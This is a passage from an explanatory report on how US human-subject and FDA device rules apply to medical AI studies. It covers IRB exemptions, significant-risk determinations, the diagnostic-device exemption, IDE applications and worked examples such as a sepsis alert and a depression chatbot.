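Other institutions are less strict. WCG, a commercial IRB company, says that many AI projects may be exempt from IRB review because they use existing or de-identified data. Pratt reports that the IRB office at UC San Diego usually does not treat local work as FDA-regulated if the university only shares existing data with an outside developer that keeps the model outside the university.

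The San Diego practice does not quite contradict NIH's position. The university's office asks whether its own staff are investigators, meaning people who direct the use of the product being tested, and sending files to a company does not make them investigators. The company may still be running an investigation, in which case it would have to find its own IRB, and the hospital that treated the patients might have no part in the review.

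The University of Washington's research office revised its interpretation of "human subject" to cover some research that puts people at risk of re-identification. Some AI studies of de-identified data now need IRB review there, regardless of how the FDA interprets "specimen". Institutions can set stricter rules than the federal ones, so the same project may need IRB approval in Seattle but not in San Diego.

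### SACHRP's case for more protection

In 2022, SACHRP approved two documents on AI that answered the same questions from HHS. The members could not agree on how to describe AI in the first, *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which HHS dates to July, but they published their answers because the technology was spreading quickly. They approved a fuller version in October.

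Both documents conclude that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses. HHS and other agencies developed the exemptions before researchers could easily combine huge datasets. Patients have to let a hospital keep records if they want treatment, so they never really choose to supply data for research. Removing names implies that nobody will later link the data to the patient, but researchers can't reliably guarantee this once someone else can match their dataset against others.

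More fundamentally, SACHRP objected that a study can invade someone's privacy without naming them. A model can infer facts that a person never disclosed, and with enough data researchers could assemble what the committee called "virtual subjects", profiles so detailed that studying them is not meaningfully different from studying identifiable people. Technical methods can strengthen anonymity, but they are complex and often make the data less useful. SACHRP therefore thought researchers were unlikely to adopt them unless regulators required it.

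The 2018 version of the Common Rule committed the government to regularly re-examining what identifiability means. In October 2022, SACHRP called that re-examination overdue. It asked the HHS Secretary to consider whether identifiability was still a useful limit on federal protection, and to define public and private information more carefully.

Developers sometimes argue that validating an algorithm is not research because it produces no generalizable knowledge. In the October document, SACHRP accepted this argument only if the algorithm will never be used beyond its original dataset. If the developer wants to use it on other people, the committee said, the work resembles developing a diagnostic test and should get the same degree of oversight.

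The comparison is good, but it shows only that the work is research. A project can be research and still have no human subjects, and SACHRP acknowledged that the existing exemption can cover much AI work. SACHRP was arguing for what the rules should be. If HHS and the FDA adopted its position in full, developers would need IRB review for de-identified data much as they do for de-identified blood. NIH has already reached roughly the same position through its interpretation of the rules.

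It is unclear how much good that review would do. The patients face no physical risk from a study of old scans, and according to the FDA's 2006 guidance, many clinicians, hospitals and companies thought even the consent requirement for leftover specimens was unnecessary. An IRB could check that the scans are anonymous, but it could do less about the harms that worried SACHRP most, which fall on groups and which boards have little power to weigh. The best argument for early review comes from Eto and Lifson, who say that the largest risks enter during the first phase of development and affect everything afterwards. For example, if a training set contains few scans of dark-skinned patients' moles, it is much cheaper to discover this before training than after a trial. But a board will notice the problem only if one of its members or advisers knows to ask about it.

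SACHRP's recommendations were never binding, and HHS terminated the committee effective 31 March 2025. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research*, a law-firm commentary (Bourque and Hesse, 2025), listed AI among the subjects of the committee's recent work. The Common Rule's definition has not moved in the direction SACHRP wanted and still excludes studies using only de-identified data, according to NIH's current page. The FDA wrote in 2018 that its effort to reconcile its rules with the Common Rule, which remains unfinished, was meant to cover de-identified specimens.

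### Following 50,000 scans through both definitions

Suppose a university team with an NIH grant wants to build software that finds lung cancer on CT scans. A hospital gives the team 50,000 scans from past patients, with all identifying information removed. The team trains the model on 40,000 scans and uses the other 10,000 to measure how many cancers it finds and how often it raises a false alarm. The software is a device because it analyses medical images to diagnose disease.

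| Stage | Common Rule | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 40,000 scans | Research, but with no human subjects | Disputed. NIH would require IRB review, but the team is not yet testing whether the device works |
| Validation on 10,000 scans, for a journal article only | Research, but with no human subjects | Probably no IRB review required |
| Validation on 10,000 scans, to support an FDA application | Research, but with no human subjects | IRB review required if scans count in the same way as specimens |

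The second and third rows differ because of an exemption for diagnostic devices. The team performs no new procedure on anyone and nobody relies on the software for a diagnosis, so the study is probably exempt from most of the device-study rules. The FDA explained in its 2018 preamble that studies with this exemption must still follow the consent and IRB rules when their data support a submission to the agency. Whether the team needs IRB approval may therefore depend on how it plans to use the results, even though the patients' position is the same in both cases.

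Small changes to the facts also change the answer under the Common Rule. If the team received named scans and removed the names itself, the patients would be human subjects, but the study would probably be exempt. If the hospital scanned new volunteers for the validation, they would be human subjects even if the team never learned their names, because the scans would come from an intervention performed for the study.

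The team should probably ask for IRB approval before it opens the 10,000 held-back scans if there is any chance the results will go to the FDA. The review may well be quick, since Pratt suggests that boards can use the expedited procedure for some diagnostic software that researchers check against an established method. Skipping review is riskier, because an application that relies on a US study must state that the study followed the consent, IRB and device-study rules, or explain why it did not and how the team protected the participants and the data. The FDA decides case by case whether to accept that explanation, and by then the team can no longer get approval in advance.

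## Deciding whether a device study poses significant risk

Once a research office concludes that a study tests a medical device, someone has to decide whether the study could seriously harm participants. If so, both the FDA and an IRB must approve it before it starts. Many other device studies need only the IRB's approval, and Eto's post for PRIM&R calls the IRB in those cases an "FDA surrogate".

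### The three routes

| Route | Which studies | Who approves the study before it starts | What the FDA receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the IDE rules | Several listed categories, including some tests of diagnostic devices | An IRB, where the consent and IRB rules apply | Usually nothing, unless the sponsor later submits the data |
| Abbreviated rules | Nonsignificant risk (NSR) | An IRB | Reports of certain problems |
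| Full IDE | Significant risk (SR) | An IRB and the FDA | An application, progress reports at least yearly, a final report and reports of problems |

The device regulation in the eCFR lists seven exempt categories, three of which matter for AI. One covers a device that the FDA has cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one, if researchers use it for the purposes on its label. A hospital could compare two cleared stroke detectors this way without an IDE, but it would lose the exemption if it tested them on children and the labels covered only adults. UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that a marketed device can become investigational when someone studies it for a new use or after certain modifications.

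Another exempt category covers consumer preference testing and tests of a modification to a device, but only if the testing is not meant to determine safety or effectiveness and does not put participants at risk. Asking radiologists which colour of outline they prefer around a suspected tumour would probably qualify. A test of a retrained model usually would not, because the researchers want to know whether the new version works better. The third category, for diagnostic devices, is the most important for AI and the hardest to apply.

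The word "exempt" causes confusion here. Chapman University's *Guidance on Assessing Risk for Studies Involving Medical Devices, Including Software Apps* (2025) warns that exemption from the IDE rules is different from an IRB's decision that a study is exempt from the human-subject rules. A study can be exempt from the IDE rules and still need IRB approval.

The sponsor of an NSR study must follow the abbreviated rules, which require it to label the device as investigational, obtain and maintain IRB approval, monitor the study, keep certain records, ensure that investigators get participants' consent, and refrain from promoting the device. Litwack explains in the workshop slides *What happens after risk determination?* that a study has an IDE "by virtue of being NSR" and complying with these rules. A start-up that skips the monitoring may therefore be running its study without an IDE.

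The labelling rule is hard to apply to software because it requires a caution on the device or its immediate package, and software has no physical surface or packaging. A notice on the login screen is probably the nearest equivalent.

Under the eCFR's *Reports*, the sponsor of an NSR study must tell the FDA about unexpected serious harms, an IRB's withdrawal of approval, a recall of the device and any use of it without consent. Progress reports and the final report go only to the IRB, so an AI study that runs smoothly can start and finish without the FDA knowing about it. Litwack's slides describe progress and final reports as not required, which is correct only for reports to the FDA.

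### What counts as significant risk

Under 21 CFR 812.3(m), an investigational device is a significant risk device if it fits any of these four descriptions:

1. It is intended as an implant and presents a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare.
2. Someone represents it as supporting or sustaining human life, and it presents a potential for serious risk.
3. It has a substantially important role in diagnosing, treating, mitigating or curing disease, or in protecting health in some other way, and it presents a potential for serious risk.
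4. It otherwise presents a potential for serious risk.

The fourth description covers any other device with a potential for serious risk, so the first three are nearly redundant. In practice, a board only has to decide whether the device has that potential. The importance of the software's function may suggest where to look for serious harm, but it does not by itself make a study significant risk.

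*IRB Guidance on use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subject Research*, a presentation by Bird, the IRB director at UT Southwestern, correctly defines SR devices but defines NSR devices too narrowly. Its NSR slide requires both that a device have no important diagnostic or therapeutic use and that it present no potential for serious risk. An important diagnostic tool whose errors could not seriously hurt anyone would fit neither definition. The regulation classifies such a tool as NSR, so a board that followed the NSR slide literally would send the FDA studies that the agency doesn't need to see.

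The regulation does not define "serious risk". The FDA's main advice on distinguishing significant from nonsignificant risk, *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006), predates the spread of machine learning in hospitals. The agency's *In Vitro Diagnostic (IVD) Device Studies* (2010), which covers tests on samples such as blood, may be more useful for AI. It treats a wrong result as a significant risk if the resulting misdiagnosis or treatment error could be life-threatening, permanently impair a body function or permanently damage the body's structure. This advice applies to most AI software only by analogy, but the analogy is close because both blood tests and diagnostic software harm people mainly by giving wrong information.

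FDA lists the harms to consider when a test result is wrong. A false positive can lead to unnecessary follow-up tests, treatment that is invasive or has harmful side effects, and psychological trauma if the disease is serious. A false negative can delay the right diagnosis, keep a patient from starting or continuing treatment, and create a false sense of security that prevents retesting. Delay alone can pose a significant risk, and *What Pharma Companies Need to Know About FDA's New Draft IVD Guidance*, an Applied Clinical Trials trade-press article on tests used in drug trials, gives the example of a result that leads participants to put off treatment until their health has irreversibly declined.

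The FDA's 2010 interpretation bases the risk decision on how severe the harm could be and gives no threshold for how likely it must be. A sponsor therefore can't establish that a study is nonsignificant risk (NSR) just by showing that its model is accurate, because a missed cancer can be fatal even if the model misses only one in a thousand. But hardly any medical software would be NSR if every conceivable path to a death counted, so boards have to decide for themselves when a danger is too remote to matter.

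In *FDA AI/ML Enabled Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, a presentation for the University of Kentucky, Smith (2024) asks whether a board should judge the risk of the current study or the risk once hospitals deploy the software. The regulation's wording supports judging the risk of the study, since the serious risk must be to a "subject", meaning someone who takes part in the investigation. Chapman University likewise tells its board to consider how the study would use the device, not the device alone, and to count the harm from any extra procedures, such as a biopsy for every participant the software flags.

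The same model can therefore be exempt in one study, NSR in a second and SR in a third. *Significant vs. Non-Significant Risk Devices*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example from physical devices. Daily-wear contact lenses are NSR, but extended-wear lenses are SR, because wearing a lens continuously for 30 days can cause injuries that daily wear normally does not.

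Smith points out that several of the FDA's newer digital-health resources were not written for IRBs or clinical trials, so boards have to extrapolate from them. The same slides include a scale for judging software, credited to Eran Odor of the commercial IRB company Advarra:

| Factor | Less risk | More risk |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Mild and easily treatable | Life-threatening or debilitating |
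| Input | Basic medical records, or data from approved devices | Signals, images, or data from unapproved devices |
| User | Health professional | Lay person |
| Urgency | Not time-sensitive | Critical or immediate |
| Logic | Simple and well explained | Complex AI that people cannot follow |
| Output | A list of options or reference information | A single directive without context |

The scale is a good set of prompts, but a board should not average the six factors, because only the first measures how bad the harm could be. The other five mostly affect whether someone would catch a mistake in time, and several resemble the criteria for whether decision-support software is a device. For example, a short, fully explained formula for insulin doses scores well on logic but could still kill a patient if one of its numbers were wrong.

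Eto and Lifson use a simpler distinction. They consider a tool riskier if it tends to "drive" clinical decisions instead of just supporting them.

### Nonsignificant risk and minimal risk

UMass Lowell tells researchers not to give "minimal risk" as their reason for calling a study NSR. The two tests have different standards and consequences. A minimal-risk finding can allow expedited review or a waiver of consent, whereas after an SR finding the sponsor must apply to the FDA.

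Suppose an app sets exercises for people recovering from a knee operation. The exercises might cause more pain and swelling than daily life does, which would put the study above minimal risk, but the study would still be NSR if they could not do lasting damage. Conversely, if a study could cause death, but the chance were no greater than in a routine examination, a board might find the risk minimal and still see a potential for serious harm.

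Some institutions prevent shortcuts by requiring the full board to meet to review nonsignificant risk (NSR) studies. Chapman University sends every new NSR study to its full board and allows expedited review in later years only if the study remains minimal risk. Bird also requires full-board review for NSR studies at UT Southwestern.

### The exemption for diagnostic devices

Much medical AI is diagnostic, so the exemption at 21 CFR 812.2(c)(3) could take many studies out of the IDE rules. The testing has to meet four conditions:

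1. It is noninvasive.
2. It does not require an invasive sampling procedure that presents significant risk.
3. It does not by design or intention introduce energy into a participant.
4. It is not used as a diagnostic procedure unless another, medically established product or procedure confirms the diagnosis.

The sponsor must also follow any labelling rules for in vitro diagnostics that apply.

Software usually meets the first three conditions easily. An ordinary blood draw counts as noninvasive, and a program that reads an existing scan puts no energy into the patient. Whether the software meets the third condition is less clear if the protocol adds a CT scan the patient would not otherwise have had, since the scanner sends X-rays through the body.

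The slides describe this exemption as one for in vitro diagnostics, and Smith asks whether a board can also use it when researchers build software from existing images. The regulation refers to "a diagnostic device" without limiting the term to tests on samples, so image-reading software seems to qualify. The slides suggest limiting the exemption to studies that use only existing data and in which researchers do not interact with participants or give images to a software company.

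The first two limits restrict the exemption to easy cases. The third has no basis in the exemption's text. Under Kentucky's suggested limits, sharing images with an outside developer would disqualify a study from the exemption, whereas UC San Diego usually treats such sharing as outside FDA rules.

The fourth condition, confirmation, causes the most trouble. According to FDA, investigators must base treatment decisions for *all* participants on an established means of diagnosis. The experimental result should not influence treatment or clinical management until the established method has settled the diagnosis. A study that gives the established test only to patients whom the software flags probably fails this condition, because nobody confirms the negative results.

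The condition is hard to apply when a clinician sees the software's output first. For example, if software outlines a suspicious spot on a chest X-ray before a radiologist reads it, the study appears to meet the condition because the radiologist's reading is an established procedure. But the reading is not an independent check, since the radiologist has already seen the software's result, and the outline may draw attention to that spot and away from the rest of the lung. Software that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans creates a similar problem, because every patient gets a normal reading but the experimental result determines who gets one first.

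Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by having the radiologist record a diagnosis before the output appears. The difficulty returns if the radiologist may change the diagnosis after seeing the output, unless another established test, such as a biopsy, settles the disagreement before anyone changes the treatment.

Sometimes no established method can confirm a device's result. FDA gives the example of a test that detects a viral infection before the body has formed antibodies. Existing antibody tests would come back negative, so they cannot confirm the result, and the study is not exempt, though it might still be NSR. When no established method exists and investigators use the results to choose treatment, the sponsor must get an IDE from the FDA if the device poses significant risk.

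AI developers often aim for results that existing tests cannot confirm. If a model predicts heart failure from a heart tracing that looks normal to cardiologists, no test available that day can show whether the prediction is right. Waiting to see who develops heart failure would answer the question, but too late to guide care. The exemption may still be available if nobody acts on the predictions, because the software is then not serving as a diagnostic procedure. But once doctors use the predictions, a study of a model that outperforms existing tests is less likely to be exempt than a study of one that matches them.

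### Who decides, and who finds out

A sponsor that thinks its study poses nonsignificant risk (NSR) explains why to the IRB. Chapman University also asks investigators for a full description of the device, reports of earlier studies, the investigational plan and the participants' characteristics. The IRB records its decision in its minutes.

If the board agrees and approves the study, enrolment can begin without any contact with the FDA. If the board decides that the device poses significant risk, 21 CFR 812.66 requires it to notify the investigator and, where appropriate, the sponsor. The sponsor then needs an IDE. According to the eCFR, the study may begin once the FDA approves the application, or 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency has told the sponsor to wait.

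The sponsor must also report the board's finding to the FDA within five working days of learning of it. UCSF tells researchers that this applies even if the study never takes place at the institution whose board made the finding. The rule makes it harder for a sponsor to look for a more lenient board without the FDA knowing. But it relies on the sponsor's honesty, because section 812.66 does not require the board to tell the FDA.

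These rules catch overly cautious board decisions much better than overly lenient ones, which are more dangerous. The FDA hears about an overly cautious decision within days and can overrule it. An overly lenient decision produces no report, so the FDA may learn of the study only after a participant is hurt or when the sponsor applies to market the product. Boards may be especially prone to lenient mistakes with AI, because a board without technical members may not recognise how a model can fail.

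A sponsor or investigator who is unsure can ask the FDA. UCSF's *Q-Submission (Pre-IDE) Meetings* describes a formal request, called a Study Risk Determination, for the FDA to decide whether a planned study is SR, NSR or exempt. UCSF's *Study Risk Determination Template* (2025) shows that the request is fairly simple, consisting of a form, the device's regulatory history, a description of the device, its proposed use and the protocol. UCSF's board need not make its own assessment if it receives the FDA's letter, and Chapman University's board must accept the FDA's decision even if the sponsor disagrees. The FDA can also notify a sponsor, without being asked, that its study needs an application.

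Institutions describe the IRB's authority differently. Florida State University's *Investigational Device Determinations* states that an IRB has "neither the responsibility nor authority" to determine whether a study needs an IDE, and that its role is to ask the researcher. Chapman University requires its full board to classify the risk if the FDA has not. These positions differ less in practice, because Florida State accepts that a board's view of the risk affects whether a study needs an IDE, and under the regulation an SR finding stops the study until the sponsor has one. The disagreement matters more for exempt studies, because the regulation gives the IRB a role in checking a claim that a study is NSR but does not assign anyone to check a claim that a study is exempt.

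The classification can also determine where a study takes place. Chapman University does not allow SR studies on campus, so its researchers must find a partner institution with suitable facilities and expertise. The rule seems sensible for safety, but it gives researchers another reason to argue for the lower-risk classification.

Outsiders have trouble seeing how boards and the FDA classify AI studies in practice. The FDA does not disclose that an IDE exists until it approves the device for marketing, unless the IDE is already public, and an NSR study has no application to disclose. Boards therefore cannot easily learn from each other's decisions. Journals could help with little effort by asking authors to state a trial's IDE status and the reason for it.

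### Example: software that reads stored images

Suppose a team runs cancer-detection software on scans from past patients, compares its answers with the final diagnoses, and reports nothing to the patients or their doctors. The software's errors can't lead to unnecessary biopsies or false reassurance, and it can't delay care that has already happened. The main remaining danger is a privacy breach, which could hurt someone but would rarely count as serious harm in the FDA's sense.

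The study is probably exempt, because nobody uses the output as a diagnostic procedure. A board that limits the exemption to tests on samples would call it NSR. SR would be hard to justify. The same reasoning applies if the software runs on scans of current patients, as long as the team hides the output from everyone who treats them.

The decision is harder if the software finds something the doctors missed. For example, it might flag what looks like an untreated tumour on a six-month-old scan from a patient the team can identify. The patient could die if the team says nothing, but passing on the raw result would let an unproven device influence care. The protocol can require a radiologist to reread the scan and contact the patient's doctor only if the radiologist also sees a tumour. The exemption probably still applies in that case, because an established method confirms the finding before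 it affects treatment. If the scans have no names attached, the team doesn't face this choice, but it also can't alert the patient.

### Example: a sepsis alert shown to nurses

Suppose a hospital tests software that monitors vital signs and laboratory results and alerts nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis. This study is probably not exempt, because nurses see the alert before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis, and the alert is meant to make them act sooner. No single quick test can confirm sepsis.

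Whether a study is NSR or SR depends on what harm the software's errors could cause. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the software flags 16 of them, along with 98 of the 980 patients who do not have it. Those 98 may get unnecessary blood tests, antibiotics or intravenous fluids. Most would suffer little harm, but antibiotics can cause severe allergic reactions, and extra fluid can be dangerous for someone with heart failure. Nurses who learn that about six in seven alerts are false might also respond more slowly to the real ones.

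The four missed patients are the greater worry, because untreated sepsis can kill within hours. Bird names sepsis and stroke as conditions in which a wrong result can keep necessary treatment from starting. A sponsor could reply that the software did not cause the delay, since the nurses would have had no alert without the study. This argument is reasonable if the hospital keeps all its usual checks and the alert only prompts a nurse to examine the patient. It fails if the alert replaces an existing screening routine or nurses start to take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well.

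NSR is therefore defensible for an alert that only adds to usual care, but SR seems the better default. The FDA counts false security among the harms of a false negative, and here it could be fatal. Nurses may become less vigilant even if the protocol instructs them not to. SR becomes very hard to avoid if the alert automatically orders antibiotics or if doctors use a low score to withhold them. Because a board could reasonably choose either classification for an alert that only adds to usual care, the sponsor should ask the FDA for a determination before the trial.

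### Example: a chatbot that treats depression

A chatbot that treats depression does not qualify for the diagnostic exemption, because it is not a diagnostic device. Unless the researchers are using a marketed product as its label directs, the study will probably be classified as nonsignificant risk (NSR) or significant risk (SR). Calling the chatbot a "wellness" product does not change this if the study tests it as a treatment, as UMass Lowell warns its researchers.

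A chatbot can make errors much like those of a diagnostic test. It may mistake a dark joke for a suicide threat and subject the participant to an upsetting and unnecessary crisis call, or it may mistake a real threat for a joke, and the participant may die. It can also give bad advice, such as encouraging someone to stop taking an antidepressant abruptly. Even if its advice is harmless, an ineffective chatbot can delay treatment if participants use it in place of a therapist while their depression gets worse.

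The case for NSR is strongest for a chatbot that offers pre-written exercises to adults with mild depression who continue their usual treatment. The researchers could exclude anyone with recent suicidal thoughts and have a clinician check on participants regularly. The board should take these precautions into account because it is judging the use of the device in this particular study. The case for SR is strongest for a chatbot that writes its own replies and serves as the main treatment for people with severe depression. That study would be at the risky end of the scale in Smith's slides for condition, logic and user, since the participant is a lay person who may be using the software alone at night.

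Many studies will fall between these extremes, and the board should look closely at how they handle emergencies. Even if a study excludes suicidal people at enrolment, participants can become suicidal later. UMass Lowell asks researchers whether a qualified human reviews high-risk outputs, and how soon. Next-day review could catch poor advice about sleep, but it would come too late for someone who tells the chatbot that they plan to kill themselves that night. If only the chatbot would respond to that message in time, its failure could be fatal, and the board should classify the study as SR.

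## What the FDA examines before an AI device trial may begin

If the hospital testing the sepsis alert asks the FDA to classify its study and the agency decides that the study poses significant risk, the hospital must apply for an investigational device exemption (IDE) before it enrols anyone. The FDA issued the IDE regulation in 1980, so the sponsor of an AI trial must work out what several of its requirements mean for a model.

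### What goes into the application

An IDE application consists mostly of a report of prior investigations and an investigational plan. If an IRB has already reviewed the plan, the sponsor may send the FDA a summary of its main parts, but the FDA can ask for the full version. According to the eCFR, the application also includes the agreement that investigators sign, the device's labelling, the consent forms and a description of how the sponsor makes and installs the device. For software, that description probably covers how the developers build each version and how they make sure every hospital runs the right one.

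The report of prior investigations covers all earlier clinical, animal and laboratory testing, and it must be thorough enough to justify the trial. For a sepsis model, the closest thing to animal testing is a retrospective test, in which the developers run the model on the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. If the model did well at the hospital that built it and badly at a second one, the sponsor must report both results. The report must also include all adverse information relevant to safety or effectiveness, published or not. That requirement is probably broad enough to cover most failures of earlier versions of the model, even if the sponsor argues that an earlier version was a different device.

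The investigational plan describes the trial itself. The table lists the plan's main parts and the report, with what each could contain for an AI model in the right-hand column. That column is an interpretation, because the regulation does not mention AI.

| Part of the application | What the regulation requires | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Report of prior investigations | All earlier testing, including adverse results | Where the training and test data came from, and accuracy by hospital and patient group |
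| Protocol | The methods, and an analysis showing that the study is scientifically sound | Who sees the output and what they may do with it |
| Risk analysis | The added risks, how the sponsor will minimise them, and who the participants are | Missed cases, false alarms, over-reliance and security breaches |
| Device description | Components, principles of operation and expected changes | Model version, inputs, outputs and compatible equipment |
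| Monitoring procedures | Written procedures for overseeing the study, and the name of any monitor | Checks that each site uses the right version and follows the protocol when an alert appears |
| Consent materials | All forms and information for participants | What the software does and how it could affect care |

### What the FDA needs to know about the model

Draft guidance on AI-enabled device software from FDA (2025) is the closest thing to official advice on the right-hand column. The agency wrote it for companies that want to market a device, but trial sponsors face many of the same questions.

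The FDA examines whether the developers tested the model on data that played no part in building it. The word "validation" causes confusion because AI developers often use it for the stage at which they tune a model, whereas the FDA uses it for objective evidence that a device can consistently do what its intended use requires. If a sponsor reports "validation accuracy" in the developers' sense, the figure will tend to be too high because it comes from data that helped shape the model.

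The FDA also wants to know whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients, which can be hard to establish when a group is small. Suppose the model detects 160 of the 200 sepsis cases in a test set, or 80 per cent. If ten of the 200 patients are pregnant and the model detects sepsis in eight of them, its rate for pregnant patients is also 80 per cent. But with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The sponsor could find more records of pregnant patients, exclude pregnant patients from the trial, or include them with closer supervision.

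Some software rejects poor-quality inputs, which can make it appear more accurate than it is. If a program rejects ten of 100 scans that show cancer and detects cancer in 81 of the other 90, its developer could report that it detects 90 per cent of cancers, although it detected only 81 of the 100. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a 2026 review of trials of AI-based health tools, recommends a separate analysis to check whether such a filter is removing the difficult cases.

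Developers must also check the ordinary code around the model. *Verification* means checking that the software meets its specification, for example that it converts a laboratory's units correctly. Even a good model can give dangerous advice if it receives a blood result in the wrong units.

Testing the software alone does not show whether people can use it safely. In its draft, the FDA asks for a description of the users, their training, the setting, the workflow and how much of the work the device automates. Engineers call the study of these things *human factors*. The hospital could run simulated night shifts before the trial to see whether nurses notice and understand the alert.

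Cybersecurity belongs in the risk analysis too, because someone who tampered with the model's inputs could suppress an alert. Congress set security requirements in 2022 for internet-connected devices, and the FDA issued final guidance on device cybersecurity in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2022 requirements apply to premarket submissions, but the FDA can ask an IDE applicant for any information relevant to its review.

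The rule for acting on the output may matter as much as the model. In the earlier example, the alert caught 16 of 20 patients with sepsis and raised 98 false alarms. A higher threshold might halve the false alarms but miss eight patients instead of four. The protocol should therefore fix the threshold and specify who responds to an alert, how quickly, and whether they may start treatment before a doctor has examined the patient. A reviewer needs these details to estimate how an error would affect a participant.

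### The 30-day clock

If the FDA does not respond to an application within 30 days, the law treats the application as approved, although the trial still needs IRB approval. This rule does not apply to emergency research without consent. For example, a sponsor testing software that guides resuscitation in unconscious patients would need the FDA's written authorisation to proceed without consent, however long the agency took.

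The FDA and IRB reviews are independent and can happen at the same time, as FDA's *IDE Approval Process* explains. Some sponsors wait for the FDA's decision before seeking IRB review because the FDA's review often leads to changes in the protocol. The agency encourages sponsors of new technologies to ask for feedback before they apply. Early feedback is probably useful for AI devices, since the FDA's 30-day review leaves little time to settle a question that the reviewers haven't seen before.

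Besides approving or rejecting a study outright, the FDA can approve it with conditions, according to guidance that is still current (FDA, 2014). Enrolment may then start immediately, but the sponsor must resolve the remaining issues within 45 days and fix any problems with the consent form before the first participant enrols.

Under a *staged approval*, the FDA lets the sponsor enrol only some of the participants at first. For example, if the agency wants a week of safety data on the first 30 people in a 300-person trial, it might approve 50, so that enrolment can continue while it reviews the data. Staging suits a locked model better than one the developers expect to retrain. The FDA advises against staging a pivotal trial (the main trial intended to support marketing) if the early results are likely to change the device's design. A small feasibility study is usually a better first step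 for developers who expect such changes.

If the FDA disapproves an application, it must give its reasons. The sponsor can fix the problems and respond at any time, or request a hearing.

### Grounds for refusal

Some of the grounds in 21 CFR 812.30 are procedural, such as breaking the rules, making a false statement or ignoring a request for information. The others concern the study itself. The FDA may disapprove it if there is reason to believe that:

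- the risks to participants outweigh the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge to be gained
- the consent is inadequate
- the study is scientifically unsound
- the device, as used, is ineffective

The FDA may also refuse a trial if starting it would be unreasonable for another reason, such as inadequate earlier testing, manufacturing controls or monitoring. The agency gives missing software validation as an example of inadequate safety data.

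Whether a study poses significant risk depends on how serious the harm could be, but when the FDA decides whether to disapprove a study, it mainly considers *probable* risks. A sepsis trial can therefore need an IDE because a missed case could be fatal, and the FDA can still approve it if the sponsor shows that the alert is unlikely to make nurses miss more cases.

The scientific standards are fairly low. The FDA calls a study unsound if it does not ask a reasonable scientific question or does not collect data related to that question. A diagnostic device may fail the effectiveness requirement if the sponsor offers no data showing that the device provides information about the condition, but a decent retrospective test would usually supply such data. The FDA expects more evidence when the risks are greater or when patients have good alternatives.

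### A weak study may still get approval

Since 2012, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has barred the FDA from disapproving an investigational device exemption (IDE) because the study may not support marketing, may not meet a data requirement for marketing, or may need another study to follow it. The FDA can only tell the sponsor about such weaknesses. It calls its suggestions "study design considerations", and sponsors may ignore them. They can cover matters such as the choice of outcomes, the control group, blinding and the sample size.

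Suppose the hospital wants to compare sepsis deaths in the year before and the year after it turns on the alert. Deaths might fall because of the alert, or because the hospital hired more nurses. The FDA might tell the hospital that this design would not support a marketing application, but it could not refuse the trial for that reason alone. It could still refuse if the study would yield too little knowledge to justify the risks. These two objections are hard to separate because both depend on how much the study can show.

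The limit makes sense for early research and for academic trials whose sponsors never intend to sell anything. But it means that FDA approval of a trial is weak evidence that the trial will produce a useful answer. The FDA's decision letter for a pivotal trial states whether the agency thinks the design could support marketing. An IRB should ask the sponsor for that letter, since a board that knows only that the trial was approved may assume that the FDA was satisfied with the design.

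### Which FDA documents on AI apply to trials

As of December 2026, the FDA appeared to have published no guidance specifically on clinical investigations of AI devices, so sponsors have to rely on documents written for other purposes. In the January 2025 draft, the FDA wrote that some of the recommendations "may apply" to IDE applications but did not specify which ones.

That document also remains a draft, and *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) still described it as one in November 2026. The FDA device centre put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its planned guidance, together with guidance on human factors information in marketing submissions. The agency finished its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024, but the updated version from August 2025, *Marketing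 Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), also covers marketing submissions.

The good machine learning practice principles, which the FDA published in 2021 with the Canadian and British regulators, cover development more generally. Several are useful in a trial, including that study participants should represent the intended patients and that developers should keep training and test data separate. But the principles are too brief for a reviewer to use them to decide, for example, how many pregnant patients a test set needs.

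In January 2026, the FDA withdrew *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*, a guidance document that had dealt more directly with clinical evidence. The guidance had adopted principles from an international group of regulators, under which a developer showed that the software's output was linked to the disease, that the software processed its inputs correctly, and that the output was useful in the intended patients. The FDA gave no reason for the withdrawal, according to *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) by the law firm Akin. Akin adds that the document had never changed what companies had to submit, so the legal effect is small. Sponsors can still organise their evidence in this way, but they can no longer cite current FDA guidance as the reason.

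### Why most AI devices never face this review

A company can bring an AI device to market without applying for an IDE if its trials pose nonsignificant risk or qualify for an exemption, or if it runs no trials. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective testing on people, as the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out. A company can often test its software on stored scans instead. The existing device used for comparison, called the *predicate*, need not use AI, as long as the new device has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

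Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026. The figure of about 1,450 given earlier came from an older version of the list. Of the 1,614 authorisations, 1,553 (96.2 per cent) used the 510(k) route. Another 40 used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and 21 used premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices. Some products appear on the list more than once because a new version may need its own authorisation. Alshahrani estimated that the list contained 1,195 distinct devices.

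Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices through the 510(k) route. The evidence behind the first device in a category matters a great deal because companies can compare their later products with that device.

Retrospective testing puts nobody at physical risk, and testing on thousands of stored scans from many hospitals may measure accuracy better than a small trial would. But it cannot show how doctors and nurses respond to the output, or whether patients do better as a result. A model can find more small tumours without saving any lives if those tumours would never have caused harm.

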